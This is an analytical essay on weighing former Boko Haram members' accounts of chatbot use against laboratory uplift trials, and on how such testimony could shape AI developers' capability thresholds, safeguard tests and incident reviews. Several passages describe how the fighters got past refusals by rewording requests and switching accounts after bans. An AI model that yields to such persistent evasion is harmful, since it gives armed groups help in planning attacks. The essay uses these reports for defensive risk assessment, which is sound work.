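| Boko Haram interviews | 27 former members, including commanders and technicians | Bombs, captured weapons, tactics, logistics | Mostly 2023–24 | None, only memories of earlier years | Remembered use and improvements | Crediting AI with changes that had other causes |
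| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | 153 novices | Five hands-on biology tasks | Mid-2025 | Novices with the internet only | Tasks completed | Too few people finished for a precise estimate |
| Zhang and colleagues' computer trial | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Mid-2025 | Novices without AI | Correct answers | Treating a copied answer as a practical skill |
| Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark | No human users | Requests based on terrorism cases | Results published July 2026 | Web searches | Refusals and usable answers | Assuming that someone could act on an answer |
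| Public chat logs | Individuals and small cells known to the police | Planning attacks | Mostly 2025 | None | Questions, answers and sometimes an attack | Missing what the user already knew |

Only the two biology trials had a human comparison group, and neither tested the kind of work that Juelich's interviewees described. The interviews cover the relevant people and tasks but have no comparison group.

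If the fighters gained more from AI than the volunteers did, training, experience or motive could explain the difference. Better models could not, because the volunteers had newer chatbots than most of the fighters.

### Confirming a laboratory result

Hong and colleagues estimated that novices with chatbots would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical biology task. Confirming that figure would require measuring the same ratio again with similar people and tasks. The former fighters' published accounts cannot confirm it because they are about bombs and raids and contain no success rates with or without AI.

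Former fighters' praise for chatbots could still be evidence that AI helps armed groups at all. The strength of that evidence depends on how often fighters would praise a chatbot that hadn't helped. Suppose a researcher initially sees a 50 percent chance that chatbots helped a unit. If 90 percent of fighters would say AI had helped when it had, and 70 percent would say so when it hadn't, one fighter's report raises that estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 percent. These numbers are invented, but the developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so the 70 percent isn't far-fetched.

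A more specific account could be much stronger evidence. For example, a former fighter might say that mechanics fixed a long-standing fault the day after they asked a chatbot about it. If 20 percent of people would tell such a story when AI had helped and 5 percent when it hadn't, hearing one would raise the estimated probability that AI helped from 50 to 80 percent.

Testimony can also show whether a pattern from a trial appears elsewhere. Hong and colleagues' chatbot users generally got further into their tasks, though few finished the central ones. *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reposted by the Dominican Republic Post, reports that Boko Haram's bomb-makers often kept laptops beside them and went back to the chatbot each time they hit a problem. This is weak evidence that chatbots help people past particular obstacles, because people also go back to a tool out of habit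 or because a commander expects them to.

### Contradicting a laboratory result

A few reliable witnesses can refute a claim that something never happens. Members of two rival Boko Haram factions described using AI to plan attacks and build bombs. According to HSToday, the prevailing view before July 2026 was that jihadists were adopting AI slowly and using it mainly for propaganda. Unless both sets of witnesses are badly wrong, that view was mistaken about Boko Haram.

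An average is much harder to contradict with witness accounts. Suppose 100 groups use a chatbot to attempt a task, 20 succeed, and 20 would have succeeded without it. The ratio of the two success rates is 1. A researcher could still interview members of ten successful groups, hear ten sincere accounts of succeeding with a chatbot, and have no reason to doubt a trial that found no effect.

Some interviews and laboratory results seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. A former ISWAP commander told Juelich, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on," according to the Dominican Republic Post, while Tech Against Terrorism found that models fully refused 57 percent of requests. These could both be right, since Tech Against Terrorism sent single requests, while the commander's group had people who could reword a question and try again on another account. If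 each attempt independently had a 57 percent chance of refusal, the chance of five refusals in a row would be about 6 percent. The real chance is probably higher, because a model that refuses a question once is likely to refuse a similar one.

Field evidence could more easily contradict the way people apply a trial's results than the results themselves. Hong and colleagues' data make an average effect above about 2.6 times unlikely for novices doing biology. If researchers documented a fivefold effect on ISWAP's vehicle repairs, it would be wrong to treat 2.6 times as a limit on what chatbots can do for insurgents, but the trial could still be right about students in Boston. Nobody has published a figure like that for any armed group.

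### Correcting the assumptions behind a trial

Testimony is most useful for choosing a trial's participants and tasks. Hong and colleagues' participants worked alone, with four hours' instruction in using chatbots, whereas Juelich's interviewees described teams of specialists. According to the Dominican Republic Post, one former JAS commander spoke of 23 people in a solar-powered room who answered questions, analysed information and trained senior commanders. That is slightly more than the 5 to 20 people reported elsewhere, but trial participants should work in teams whichever number is right.

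HSToday reports that the teams also continued to have help from their outside trainers, whom they could ask when a chatbot refused to answer. A trial leaves out most of this training and support if it ends at the first refusal or gives participants only an afternoon to practise. In Boko Haram, a specialist often asked the chatbot on behalf of someone else, which a trial doesn't reproduce if the same person types the question and does the work. Advice can get garbled when it is passed on, or an experienced bomb-maker can correct it before anyone acts on it.

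The choice of tasks in a trial also matters. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that governments and companies should concentrate on the "operational middle ground", meaning the use of AI to solve the routine problems of running an armed group. A trial of that kind of help should include tasks involving faulty engines and unfamiliar equipment.

A better trial might recruit teams of working mechanics and give them a month to repair unfamiliar machinery. In the teams using AI, one member would first get several weeks of training in how to use it. The comparison teams would need equally long training in using manuals and search engines, since otherwise the trial would measure the value of extra training as well as AI. Judges would record how many repairs worked, how long they took and which ones damaged the machine.

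It is unclear whether such a trial would find a larger effect than Hong and colleagues did. Trained users should get more out of a chatbot, which would raise p1, the success rate with AI. But skilled mechanics would also solve more problems without one, which would raise p0, the success rate without AI.

Researchers can use testimony this way without trusting the fighters' opinion of AI. They need to know roughly how the teams worked, and former members can describe that better than they can estimate what would have happened without a chatbot. However, the results of a trial modelled on ISWAP wouldn't apply to the lone attackers in the court records, who had no trainers and usually nobody to correct a bad answer.

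### What else the foreign trainers may have taught

The outsiders who taught Boko Haram to use chatbots may also have taught other skills. According to HSToday, Juelich thinks AI skills spread between armed groups through channels they already used to share other military skills. If an instructor taught both chatbots and explosives, fighters might credit the chatbot with what they learned about explosives from the instructor. The published accounts describe what the trainers taught about AI, but don't establish whether they taught anything else.

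*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the spread of skills from conflict zones and AI-assisted attack planning as separate pathways to catastrophic terrorism. The distinction is useful in theory, but the same people may have brought both the skills and the AI-assisted planning to Boko Haram's camps.

Suppose a faction's raids succeeded 20 percent of the time before the trainers came and 35 percent of the time afterwards. If AI explains the whole rise, p0 is 20 percent and the ratio is 35/20 = 1.75. If the trainers' other lessons explain all of it, the group would have reached 35 percent without AI, so the ratio is 35/35 = 1.0. More generally, if s is the share of the rise that the other lessons explain,

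AI ratio = 35 / (20 + 15s).

If s is one half, the ratio is about 1.27. An interviewer who learns only that raids improved after the trainers came can't tell which of these values is right, even if the witnesses are honest.

The true ratio could also lie outside the range of 1.0 to 1.75, which assumes that nothing else changed and that AI did no harm. If the army was strengthening its bases and success would otherwise have fallen to 15 percent, AI's ratio would be 35/15, or about 2.3, assuming that the trainers taught nothing else of use. If the other lessons alone would have raised success to 40 percent and bad answers from chatbots held the group back, the ratio would be 35/40, or just under 0.9.

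Experienced people may well account for much of an improvement. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how the Islamic State built increasingly lethal car bombs in Iraq and Syria through trial and error. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the quality of the bombs fell, mainly because so many skilled engineers were dying. The group lost what scholars call tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily write down. A foreign expert could pass some of it on by working beside a local bomb-maker. A chatbot can supply written instructions and answer questions, but it can't watch the bomb-maker work.

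### Comparing camps, dates and factions

A camp that had the trainers but no AI team would be the most useful comparison. Suppose two camps both start with a 20 percent success rate and receive the same lessons in tactics and weapons. One also gets laptops and chatbot accounts, and its success rate rises to 35 percent, while the other's rises to 28 percent. The second camp's rate is an estimate of what the first would have achieved without AI, so the estimated ratio of success with AI to success without it is 35/28 = 1.25.

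That estimate assumes the camps would otherwise have improved equally. One might have a better commander or face weaker army units. If such differences could shift the result by up to 3 percentage points in either direction, p0 for the first camp is between 25 and 31 percent, and the ratio is between about 1.1 and 1.4. This is still much narrower than the original range. A researcher would have to find such a pair of camps, and leaders may have put the AI teams where they already expected the best results.

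Dates can help separate the effect of AI from that of other lessons if the two came at different times. If trainers taught a camp about explosives in March but its chatbot accounts didn't work until September, any improvement between those months couldn't be due to the accounts. A period when a unit lost its AI would be equally informative. If a subscription lapsed or the laptop broke and repairs went on as well as before, the chatbot probably wasn't helping much by then, although the technicians might have kept what they had already learned from it.

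Researchers could also ask former members what happened after a bomb-maker died. HSToday suggests that dedicated units and equipment make a faction's AI capability last longer than any one member's knowledge. If so, camps with an AI team should recover faster from losing an expert than camps without one, unlike the Islamic State in Mosul. Former members could probably remember how long the bombs stayed bad and whether a replacement arrived from another camp.

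Comparing ISWAP with JAS is less promising because both factions adopted AI, so neither shows what would have happened without it. They also had different targets and were fighting each other, and a change in the war between them could affect both at once. But the factions got their AI training through different contacts, so if the same kind of problem became easier for both soon after chatbots arrived, one trainer's other lessons couldn't explain it.

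Raids are too rare for precise comparisons. A researcher would need nearly 700 independent raids from each camp to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 28 and 35 percent at the usual significance level. No former fighter could describe that many, and memories of the raids would add errors. Vehicle repairs, weapon faults and failed detonations happen more often and depend less on what the enemy does. It makes more sense to measure AI's effect on those first and treat its effect on whole attacks as a separate problem.

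### Four readings of the same evidence

Juelich makes a strong case that outsiders underestimated armed groups' practical use of AI. Researchers who study public channels can see propaganda, but not a fighter's private request for help with a broken weapon. Both factions reportedly assigned trusted technicians to their AI teams and paid for subscriptions. Technicians are valuable to an insurgency, so its leaders must have thought the tools were worth having. They could have been wrong, but the investment is better evidence of serious use than an enthusiastic quotation.

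Sceptics who think the danger from generative AI is often overstated can accept that militants use chatbots and still point out that there is little evidence this has significantly improved what militants can do. Terrorists have usually favoured cheap, reliable tools over advanced ones. Attacks with vehicles and knives have killed many people, while predictions of destructive cyberterrorism have so far not come true. A tool can also seem more useful than it is, especially to someone who can't check its answers.

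*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to building a weapon, and that a group also needs materials, organisation and the will to use it. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and supplies may avoid indiscriminate killing even if they are capable of it.

The sceptics' point about cheap tools also weakens their own case, because chatbots are cheap, easy to use and available almost anywhere with an internet connection. Broekaert and Clarke cite the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent groups adopt technologies with these qualities. They expect AI to make the more likely kinds of terrorism only moderately worse, but warn that small gains in efficiency can add up.

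Small gains at each stage of an operation can add up, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an operation has six stages, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and fails if any stage fails. Its overall chance of success is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. If AI raises each stage to 84 percent, the overall chance rises to 35 percent, a third higher. But if AI raises only five stages to 84 percent and its bad advice cuts the sixth to 60 percent, the overall chance is about 25 percent, slightly worse than without AI. Whether small gains accumulate therefore depends on how often the group catches mistakes.

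Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, is more confident that AI already helps. In the university's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups*, he calls it a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. This is plausible for an organised group, because a group with bombs, vehicles and experienced people can use an answer that would be worthless to a beginner. Klein also says AI allows "trial and error without necessarily having to try." A commander could ask a chatbot to find weaknesses in several plans and send men on only one, which might save some of their lives even if none of the advice was new.

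### Disagreements about fact and about emphasis

Much of this disagreement is about emphasis. Klein, Broekaert and Clarke, and the sceptics could all accept Vision of Humanity's account of fighters using AI to get better at what they already did. That account might reassure someone worried mainly about new weapons of mass destruction, but it might not reassure a soldier at an army base in Borno, since a more efficient version of an old attack can still kill him.

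Broekaert and Clarke wrote that there was no proof yet that the uses of AI Islamic State supporters were discussing online had appeared in actual attacks. They had searched the public channels of the group's main chat server, but not its private chats, in English, French, Arabic, Pashto and Urdu. They did not search in Hausa or Kanuri, which many Boko Haram members speak. Their search could easily have missed what was happening in camps around Lake Chad, so it is weak evidence against what the interviews report about armed groups' use of AI in 2023 and 2024. Broekaert and Clarke also say that the small number of known cases reflects the limits of what researchers can see.

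Another factual question is who adopted the technology first. Broekaert and Clarke describe innovation in the Islamic State as mostly bottom-up: supporters or fighters try something, and the organisation later approves it in official propaganda. In June 2025 the magazine of its Afghan branch became the first to give supporters guidance on AI, which they found technically shallow. Juelich's interviewees, however, described Islamic State operatives teaching commanders to use chatbots from about 2023. If they are right, part of the organisation was running practical training roughly two years before the magazine published its basic tips. The two accounts can both be true, because the organisation has reason to keep what it teaches in private out of a magazine that anyone can read. But that would mean analysts can't judge the organisation's abilities from its propaganda.

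Klein's claim about trial and error also conflicts with some of the testimony. According to eNCA, the motorcycle riders cleared the trench after repeated practice, so AI didn't spare that group trial and error. It may reduce trial and error for plans that a commander can compare on paper. Physical skills still take practice, and Broekaert and Clarke cite research by Michael Kenney, who considers practical experience far more valuable to terrorists than abstract technical knowledge.

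Nobody has the evidence to settle whether AI made any group measurably more dangerous. Juelich's study doesn't measure the size of the effect, and Small Wars Journal notes that she acknowledges the limits of her research. Her interviews refute the claim that jihadists hardly use AI for operations, but not the claim that evidence of greater capability is limited, because there is still no success rate without AI to compare against.

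### An interview that would measure more

*Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) shows how to look for that missing comparison during a war. The researchers studied volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, which are local aid groups. After a survey, they interviewed nine people who had used generative AI in their relief work and six who hadn't. They asked users what had led them to try AI, what they entered, how they checked the output and when they chose not to use it. They asked non-users why they didn't use it and what they used instead.

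The answers about alternatives are a start towards estimating p0. Fifteen online interviews of 45 to 60 minutes can't measure AI's effect. The researchers could also choose interviewees only from survey respondents who had agreed to further contact. But interviewers could adapt the questions for former fighters.

Interviewers could ask about a practical problem first and leave AI until later. A former mechanic, for example, might describe the last three vehicles his unit had trouble repairing, whether or not anyone asked a chatbot about them. Asking for the last three makes it harder for him to choose the best stories and brings in failures he might not think worth mentioning. Starting with the repairs also lets him bring up AI himself.

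For each problem, the former fighter and the interviewer could build a timeline of when the fault appeared, what people tried, when they asked for help, what answer they got and what happened next. Few people remember exact dates, but he may know that something happened before the rains or after a particular commander died. The order of events matters most, because if the repair had begun to work before anyone asked the chatbot, the chatbot can't have caused the improvement.

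The interviewer should then ask where else the group could have found help, such as another camp or a foreign trainer. An independent mechanic could then read the account with every mention of AI removed and estimate how likely the group was to solve the problem by itself. The estimate could be wrong, but the fighter's opinion of chatbots wouldn't affect it.

Researchers also need to talk to people who didn't use AI themselves: fighters in camps without a team, members who left before the chatbots arrived, and lower-ranking men who only heard the advice. These lower-ranking men did benefit from AI if the advice worked, so they don't belong in the comparison group, but they can say whether anything changed. Reports should include how many people the researchers asked about each use and how many said no. Juelich told Al Jazeera that roughly 10 of the 27 interviewees had discussed the use of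 AI. The Dominican Republic Post carries this in a passage about bomb-making, so she may have meant its use in bombs. If so, the other 17 may have said their units never used it that way, or they may not have known, which would have very different implications.

Before starting, the researchers should write down what each explanation predicts. If chatbots caused the improvement, it should appear soon after a unit got access, and mainly on the problems people took to the chatbot. If the trainers' other lessons caused it, skills they taught in person should improve too, including in camps without AI. The researchers should also say in advance which results would be evidence against AI as the cause. They could leave the predictions with a university or another trusted body if publishing them might tip off the people they hoped to interview.

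Suppose interviewers collect 30 problems that units took to a chatbot and 30 similar problems from units that had none. If the units with a chatbot solved 18 and the others solved 12, the ratio of success rates is 60/40 = 1.5, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.9 to 2.5. That interval is nearly as wide as Hong and colleagues', and it is too narrow if several problems come from the same camp or if people took only their hardest problems to the chatbot. But the estimate would be for members of an armed group doing their own work, which no public trial has produced.

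## How field testimony could inform dangerous-capability thresholds

Even a good estimate of how much AI helps an armed group has little practical use unless it can change what developers and governments do. AI developers have set dangerous-capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say stronger protections must apply. They mostly use tests and trials to judge whether a model has reached one. The thresholds concern far larger disasters than the attacks former Boko Haram members described.

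### Chemical and biological thresholds at three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

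Anthropic doesn't name the tests that would settle either question. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its evaluations and, "as appropriate", any other evidence it considered. Testimony could count as other evidence, but the company has no obligation to look for it.

The wording of a threshold affects which testimony would matter. Anthropic revised its higher threshold in May 2026, to track the threat more closely according to Anthropic (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic has since reported that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. A reliable account of a team getting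 significant help with a new weapon would have been strong evidence under the old wording. Under the new wording, it would also have to show that the model had replaced a scarce expert.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical level for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The Critical level includes helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats. OpenAI relies on automated tests, followed where necessary by closer examination such as expert red teaming. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new framework was on the way, but OpenAI was still applying the existing one on 1 September,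 when it classified its Astra model in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses 2023 AI models as its baseline. For conventional weapons, former fighters who surrendered in 2021 or 2022 could describe much the same baseline as OpenAI's.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, concerns actors with low to medium resources. A model reaches the threshold if the uplift it gives them would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs "early warning" evaluations meant to alert it before a model reaches that threshold.

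None of the three developers has a threshold for conventional explosives or battlefield help. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A more powerful roadside bomb is neither new nor harmful on that scale. Anthropic mentions weapons development as a field where automated research could be dangerous, but for now it evaluates only research on AI itself.

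Both companies forbid help with bombs and attacks and try to block it. But if a new model were much better at helping bomb-makers, neither company's thresholds would require stronger protections.

### What the laws require developers to report

The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and Paskov and colleagues note that laws in California and New York require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act.

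Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public safety, which could include conventional attacks. They set their own thresholds. The Code lists human uplift studies as a possible evaluation, and interviews and past incidents as other sources of information. Of the six frameworks and laws discussed here, it offers the clearest way to use testimony. But Meta, whose chatbot the former fighters also named, declined to sign.

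California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Conventional explosives aren't on the list. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on catastrophic harm.

The three also differ in how quickly developers must report an incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York allows 72 hours. The EU Code allows 10 days when a developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model led to someone's death.

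Suppose a former commander gives a plausible account of how a chatbot helped his group build a car bomb that killed 60 people in Nigeria. The American duties probably wouldn't apply, because the bomb was conventional and people built it. The EU duty might apply, since his account could give the developer reason to suspect a link between the chatbot and the deaths, although it isn't obvious that deaths in Nigeria would count.

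### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision in May 2025

Developers already act on uncertain evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters against help with biological weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. The threshold for these protections was similar to the lower one in Anthropic's current policy, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

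One piece of evidence was a small trial that Anthropic describes in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people who also had an unfiltered version of the model scored 63 percent, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a sign of significant extra risk.

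By that rule the model had passed, but Anthropic judged the result close enough to 2.8 that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger protections. That was sensible with so few participants. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on each average. If both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Those are extreme cases, but the range between them includes both limits.

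The ratio also could not have reached the upper limit. With the internet group at 25 percent, it would have been only 4 even if everyone using Claude had written a perfect plan.

Other results were mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on another. It beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and the threshold for concern was 27. Every plan in the trial, whether made with or without Claude, contained critical failures. But outside testers thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon.

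The trial was only one reason for the decision. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous model to prepare the protections in advance, partly to gain practice with them. It could also withdraw them if further tests showed that they were unnecessary. An unneeded filter would use some computing power and block some legitimate questions, but a missing one might contribute to a catastrophe. A developer therefore doesn't need to be sure that a model is dangerous before adding protections.

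The same reasoning could apply to testimony, within limits. Anthropic had already built the protections, so it could act on weak evidence fairly easily. Its decision is a poorer guide to whether a company would withdraw a popular model on equally weak evidence.

OpenAI followed a similar course with Astra in 2026. It first announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, then gathered more evidence and concluded that the model had them. Testimony could start a similar process, even if it is too weak to show on its own that a model has crossed a threshold.

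### Choosing threat scenarios

Before testing a model, a developer has to imagine who might misuse it and how. Anthropic developed its ASL-3 scenarios with biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and other organizations. These specialists know which steps in making a weapon are difficult, but they may not know how an insurgent group divides up the work.

Cases of real attackers have already influenced the debate about scenarios. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that such work requires tacit knowledge. His case shows that one determined person did the syntheses without an expert beside him. It can't show how many others tried and failed, and making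 an explosive is different from growing a virus.

The Boko Haram interviews suggest a scenario in which an established group uses AI to improve bombs, repairs and planning. This scenario would be realistic because terrorist groups can't easily risk failed experiments, as CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out. GNET notes a lack of formal frameworks for addressing terrorist use of AI and proposes a dedicated channel for intelligence about it.

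Smaller attacks can add up to as much expected harm as a rare disaster. For example, a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people means 100 expected deaths, as many as five car bombs that each kill 20. Developers might still give priority to the rare disaster because society would find it harder to recover from, but that is a reason to keep conventional attacks in a separate, lower tier rather than leave them out.

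Old testimony is still useful for choosing test scenarios, because how armed groups organise changes more slowly than AI models do. Developers can add a scenario on the basis of one unverified account, since at worst they run an unnecessary test. But no account should be enough to justify removing a scenario, because former fighters have reason to hide the most dangerous requests.

### Setting the skill and persistence of test users

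One of Anthropic's two thresholds describes a user with a basic technical background, and the other describes a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. ISWAP's AI team, which has experienced bomb-makers and outside trainers, fits neither description.

Anthropic says it wants its well-resourced team to realistically represent actual threat actors, and interviews are one of the few ways to find out what is realistic. In its ASL-3 report, the company lists among its uncertainties how long people need access to a model before it helps them, and how many potential attackers there are. Former members of an armed group's AI team could say how many months they practiced before the model's answers became useful. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that its planning trials leave out attackers'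 persistence.

A developer could therefore add a test with teams of experienced technicians who have two months and a coach. Descriptions from 2024 would probably understate the skill of a unit that has kept practising since, though a unit that lost its best people could have got worse. The developer should treat the old descriptions as a starting point and make some test teams stronger.

A false account could still distort the test. If a former commander claimed his AI team was twice its real size to impress a researcher, the developer might base the test on the inflated number and overestimate the risk. The developer could guard against this by running the test with both small and large teams. If the results were similar, it wouldn't matter whether the commander had told the truth about the team's size.

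Testing more people is expensive, and developers already make decisions based on tests with very few people. MCNAIR notes that some of the human evaluations behind Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Dismissing the interviews just because only 27 people took part would therefore be inconsistent. The better objection is that the experts worked with the model under known conditions, while the former fighters described events from memory.

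### Judging safeguards against organised groups

Under the ASL-3 standard, safeguards must be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Persistence could mean one person trying for a week, or a group whose members share what they learn. Juelich's interviewees described the second kind. According to HSToday, trained users switched accounts when a company blocked one or when it became risky to use.

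Anthropic runs a programme that pays outsiders who find ways past its filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company reached its goal of building an internal system at least as good at this as the programme's hundreds of participants combined. That is a demanding test of the filters, but the goal covered only chemical and biological weapons. It also measured how well testers find weaknesses, not whether a group can keep using the service after the company has banned some of its members.

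A company could test that by giving a team several accounts and banning any that its monitors caught. The team would share its methods and keep going for a month. The company would record how many useful answers the team got and how long the monitors took to connect the accounts. The team could use harmless stand-ins for dangerous questions.

The age of the testimony matters most here, because the interviews can't show whether the same methods would still work. They can still suggest which behaviour to test. If one account turned out to be invented, the company would have wasted a month of testing but still learned something about its safeguards.

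Some failures won't show up in any test of the filters. The Next Web's article reports that Anthropic ran 133 million conversations with contractors while its bioweapon filters were switched off. An armed group might find such a gap by accident, and a former member's account could be the first sign of it.

### Triggering a review after release

Anthropic's policy requires extra risk analyses between its regular reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that one it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. New evidence about people misusing an existing model doesn't trigger this requirement. Anthropic could choose to respond at once, but otherwise it might not publish its assessment of a study like Juelich's until the next Risk Report, up to six months later.

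A better rule would match the AI company's response to the strength of the evidence. One detailed account would be enough for the company to search its records and try the reported questions on its current models. Separate accounts from people who had little chance to confer, or one account that matched a log or a recovered device, would start a formal review with a deadline. Permanent changes to the safeguards would require a test of current models, though the company could make temporary changes sooner if the possible harm were serious.

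Under this rule, a single account wouldn't be enough to force a permanent change, and it shouldn't be enough to block one either. If a former fighter said that chatbots had been useless, a company shouldn't cancel a planned improvement for that reason alone. Reviewers should grade each source's reliability separately from the credibility of what he says, as intelligence services do, and record who first made each claim.

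The company may have retired the model the witness used by the time a review starts. This is a weak reason to close the case, because the replacement is probably more capable. Reviewers should check whether the current models give help that is at least as good.

### One update in numbers

The example below uses illustrative numbers to show how a developer might combine these rules. Suppose ten former members say that in 2024 their group could regularly get past a chatbot's refusals about explosives. Before hearing them, the developer thought there was a 20 percent chance of this, or odds of 0.25 (0.2/0.8). Each report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 2.

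If the ten witnesses were independent, the developer would multiply the odds by 2 ten times, or by 1,024, and would be more than 99 percent sure. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for effective witnesses reduces ten people to about 2.7. The developer can use that number as the exponent:

new odds = 0.25 × 2^2.7 ≈ 1.6.

Odds of 1.6 correspond to a probability of about 62 percent. The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates, so it gives only a rough discount for yes-or-no reports. The result also depends heavily on the correlation, and would be 91 percent if the correlation were 0.1 and 43 percent if it were 0.6.

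The 62 percent probability applies to the safeguards in place in 2024. If there is a 60 percent chance that such a weakness has survived later improvements, and the developer leaves new weaknesses out of the calculation, the probability for the current safeguards is 0.62 × 0.6, or about 37 percent. A single witness would have raised the 2024 probability to only 33 percent, and the current one to about 20 percent.

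If the developer runs a new test whenever the current probability of the weakness is above 30 percent, the testimony of all ten witnesses would trigger a test, but that of one alone would not. A good test team has an 80 percent chance of finding the weakness if it exists, so finding nothing would lower the probability from 37 to about 11 percent. If the team does find it, the developer has current evidence and no longer needs to rely on what the former fighters remember.

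### Hersman's proposed fusion centre

A developer could estimate those numbers better if it knew what other companies and intelligence agencies had seen. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" in the United States, where government officials and company staff with security clearances would pool such information. Hersman wrote it after the government forced Anthropic to take down two models in June 2026 and allowed them back at the end of the month. She argues that the two sides had improvised the rules without a shared set of facts.

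Companies would share suspicious patterns of use, dangerous questions and answers, and findings about what their models can do, while agencies would share intelligence about people who might misuse the models. The centre would also run classified tests of models and warn of threats. Anthropic has written that governments know more than it does about threat actors' plans. Companies, however, have information that agencies lack. According to WDBO, a September 2026 Anthropic report described attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

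Hersman told the Washington Examiner that interviews like Juelich's could become "incredibly valuable" when combined with other information. For example, if a former commander described a training session held in a particular month, a company might find a group of new accounts from around that time, and an agency might know that a foreign instructor had travelled to the region. None of these would prove much alone, but together they could show that the session took place.

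However, the centre might do little with testimony about bombs and motorcycles at first, because Hersman wants it to start with biological risks and prioritise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. She expects it to add other topics later.

Secrecy would also make the centre's conclusions hard to check. Hersman expects clearances to remain limited to a small number of US citizens, so a researcher in Cambridge or Maiduguri might never learn how the centre had used her interviews. If the same former commander had spoken to a researcher, a journalist and Nigerian intelligence, the centre could receive his story three times under different labels and mistake repetition for corroboration, as officials did with Curveball. It would need to trace every claim to the person who first made it.

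Interviewees could face more serious consequences. A rank, a camp and a date may be enough to identify someone, and a man who agreed to talk to an academic didn't necessarily agree to help an intelligence service. Hersman would bar the use of shared data for law enforcement and keep the centre out of intelligence collection, but American rules wouldn't protect an interviewee from his former comrades or from another country's army. Other former fighters might refuse to talk if they heard that interviews ended up with intelligence agencies. Researchers could share their findings without names or transcripts, but then the centre couldn't judge how reliable each witness was.

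Companies have their own reasons to withhold information. Records of a terrorist group using a chatbot could lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and expensive new safeguards. Hersman suggests legal protection for companies that share in good faith, which would encourage them to take part but might also shield them from deserved criticism. She notes that companies may face penalties under export-control law for passing on sensitive findings about weapons, which can make it safer to stay silent. They might also worry that pooling information would break competition law.

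She would exclude identifiable user logs from what companies share. This would protect ordinary users but make it harder to match a former fighter's account to particular conversations.

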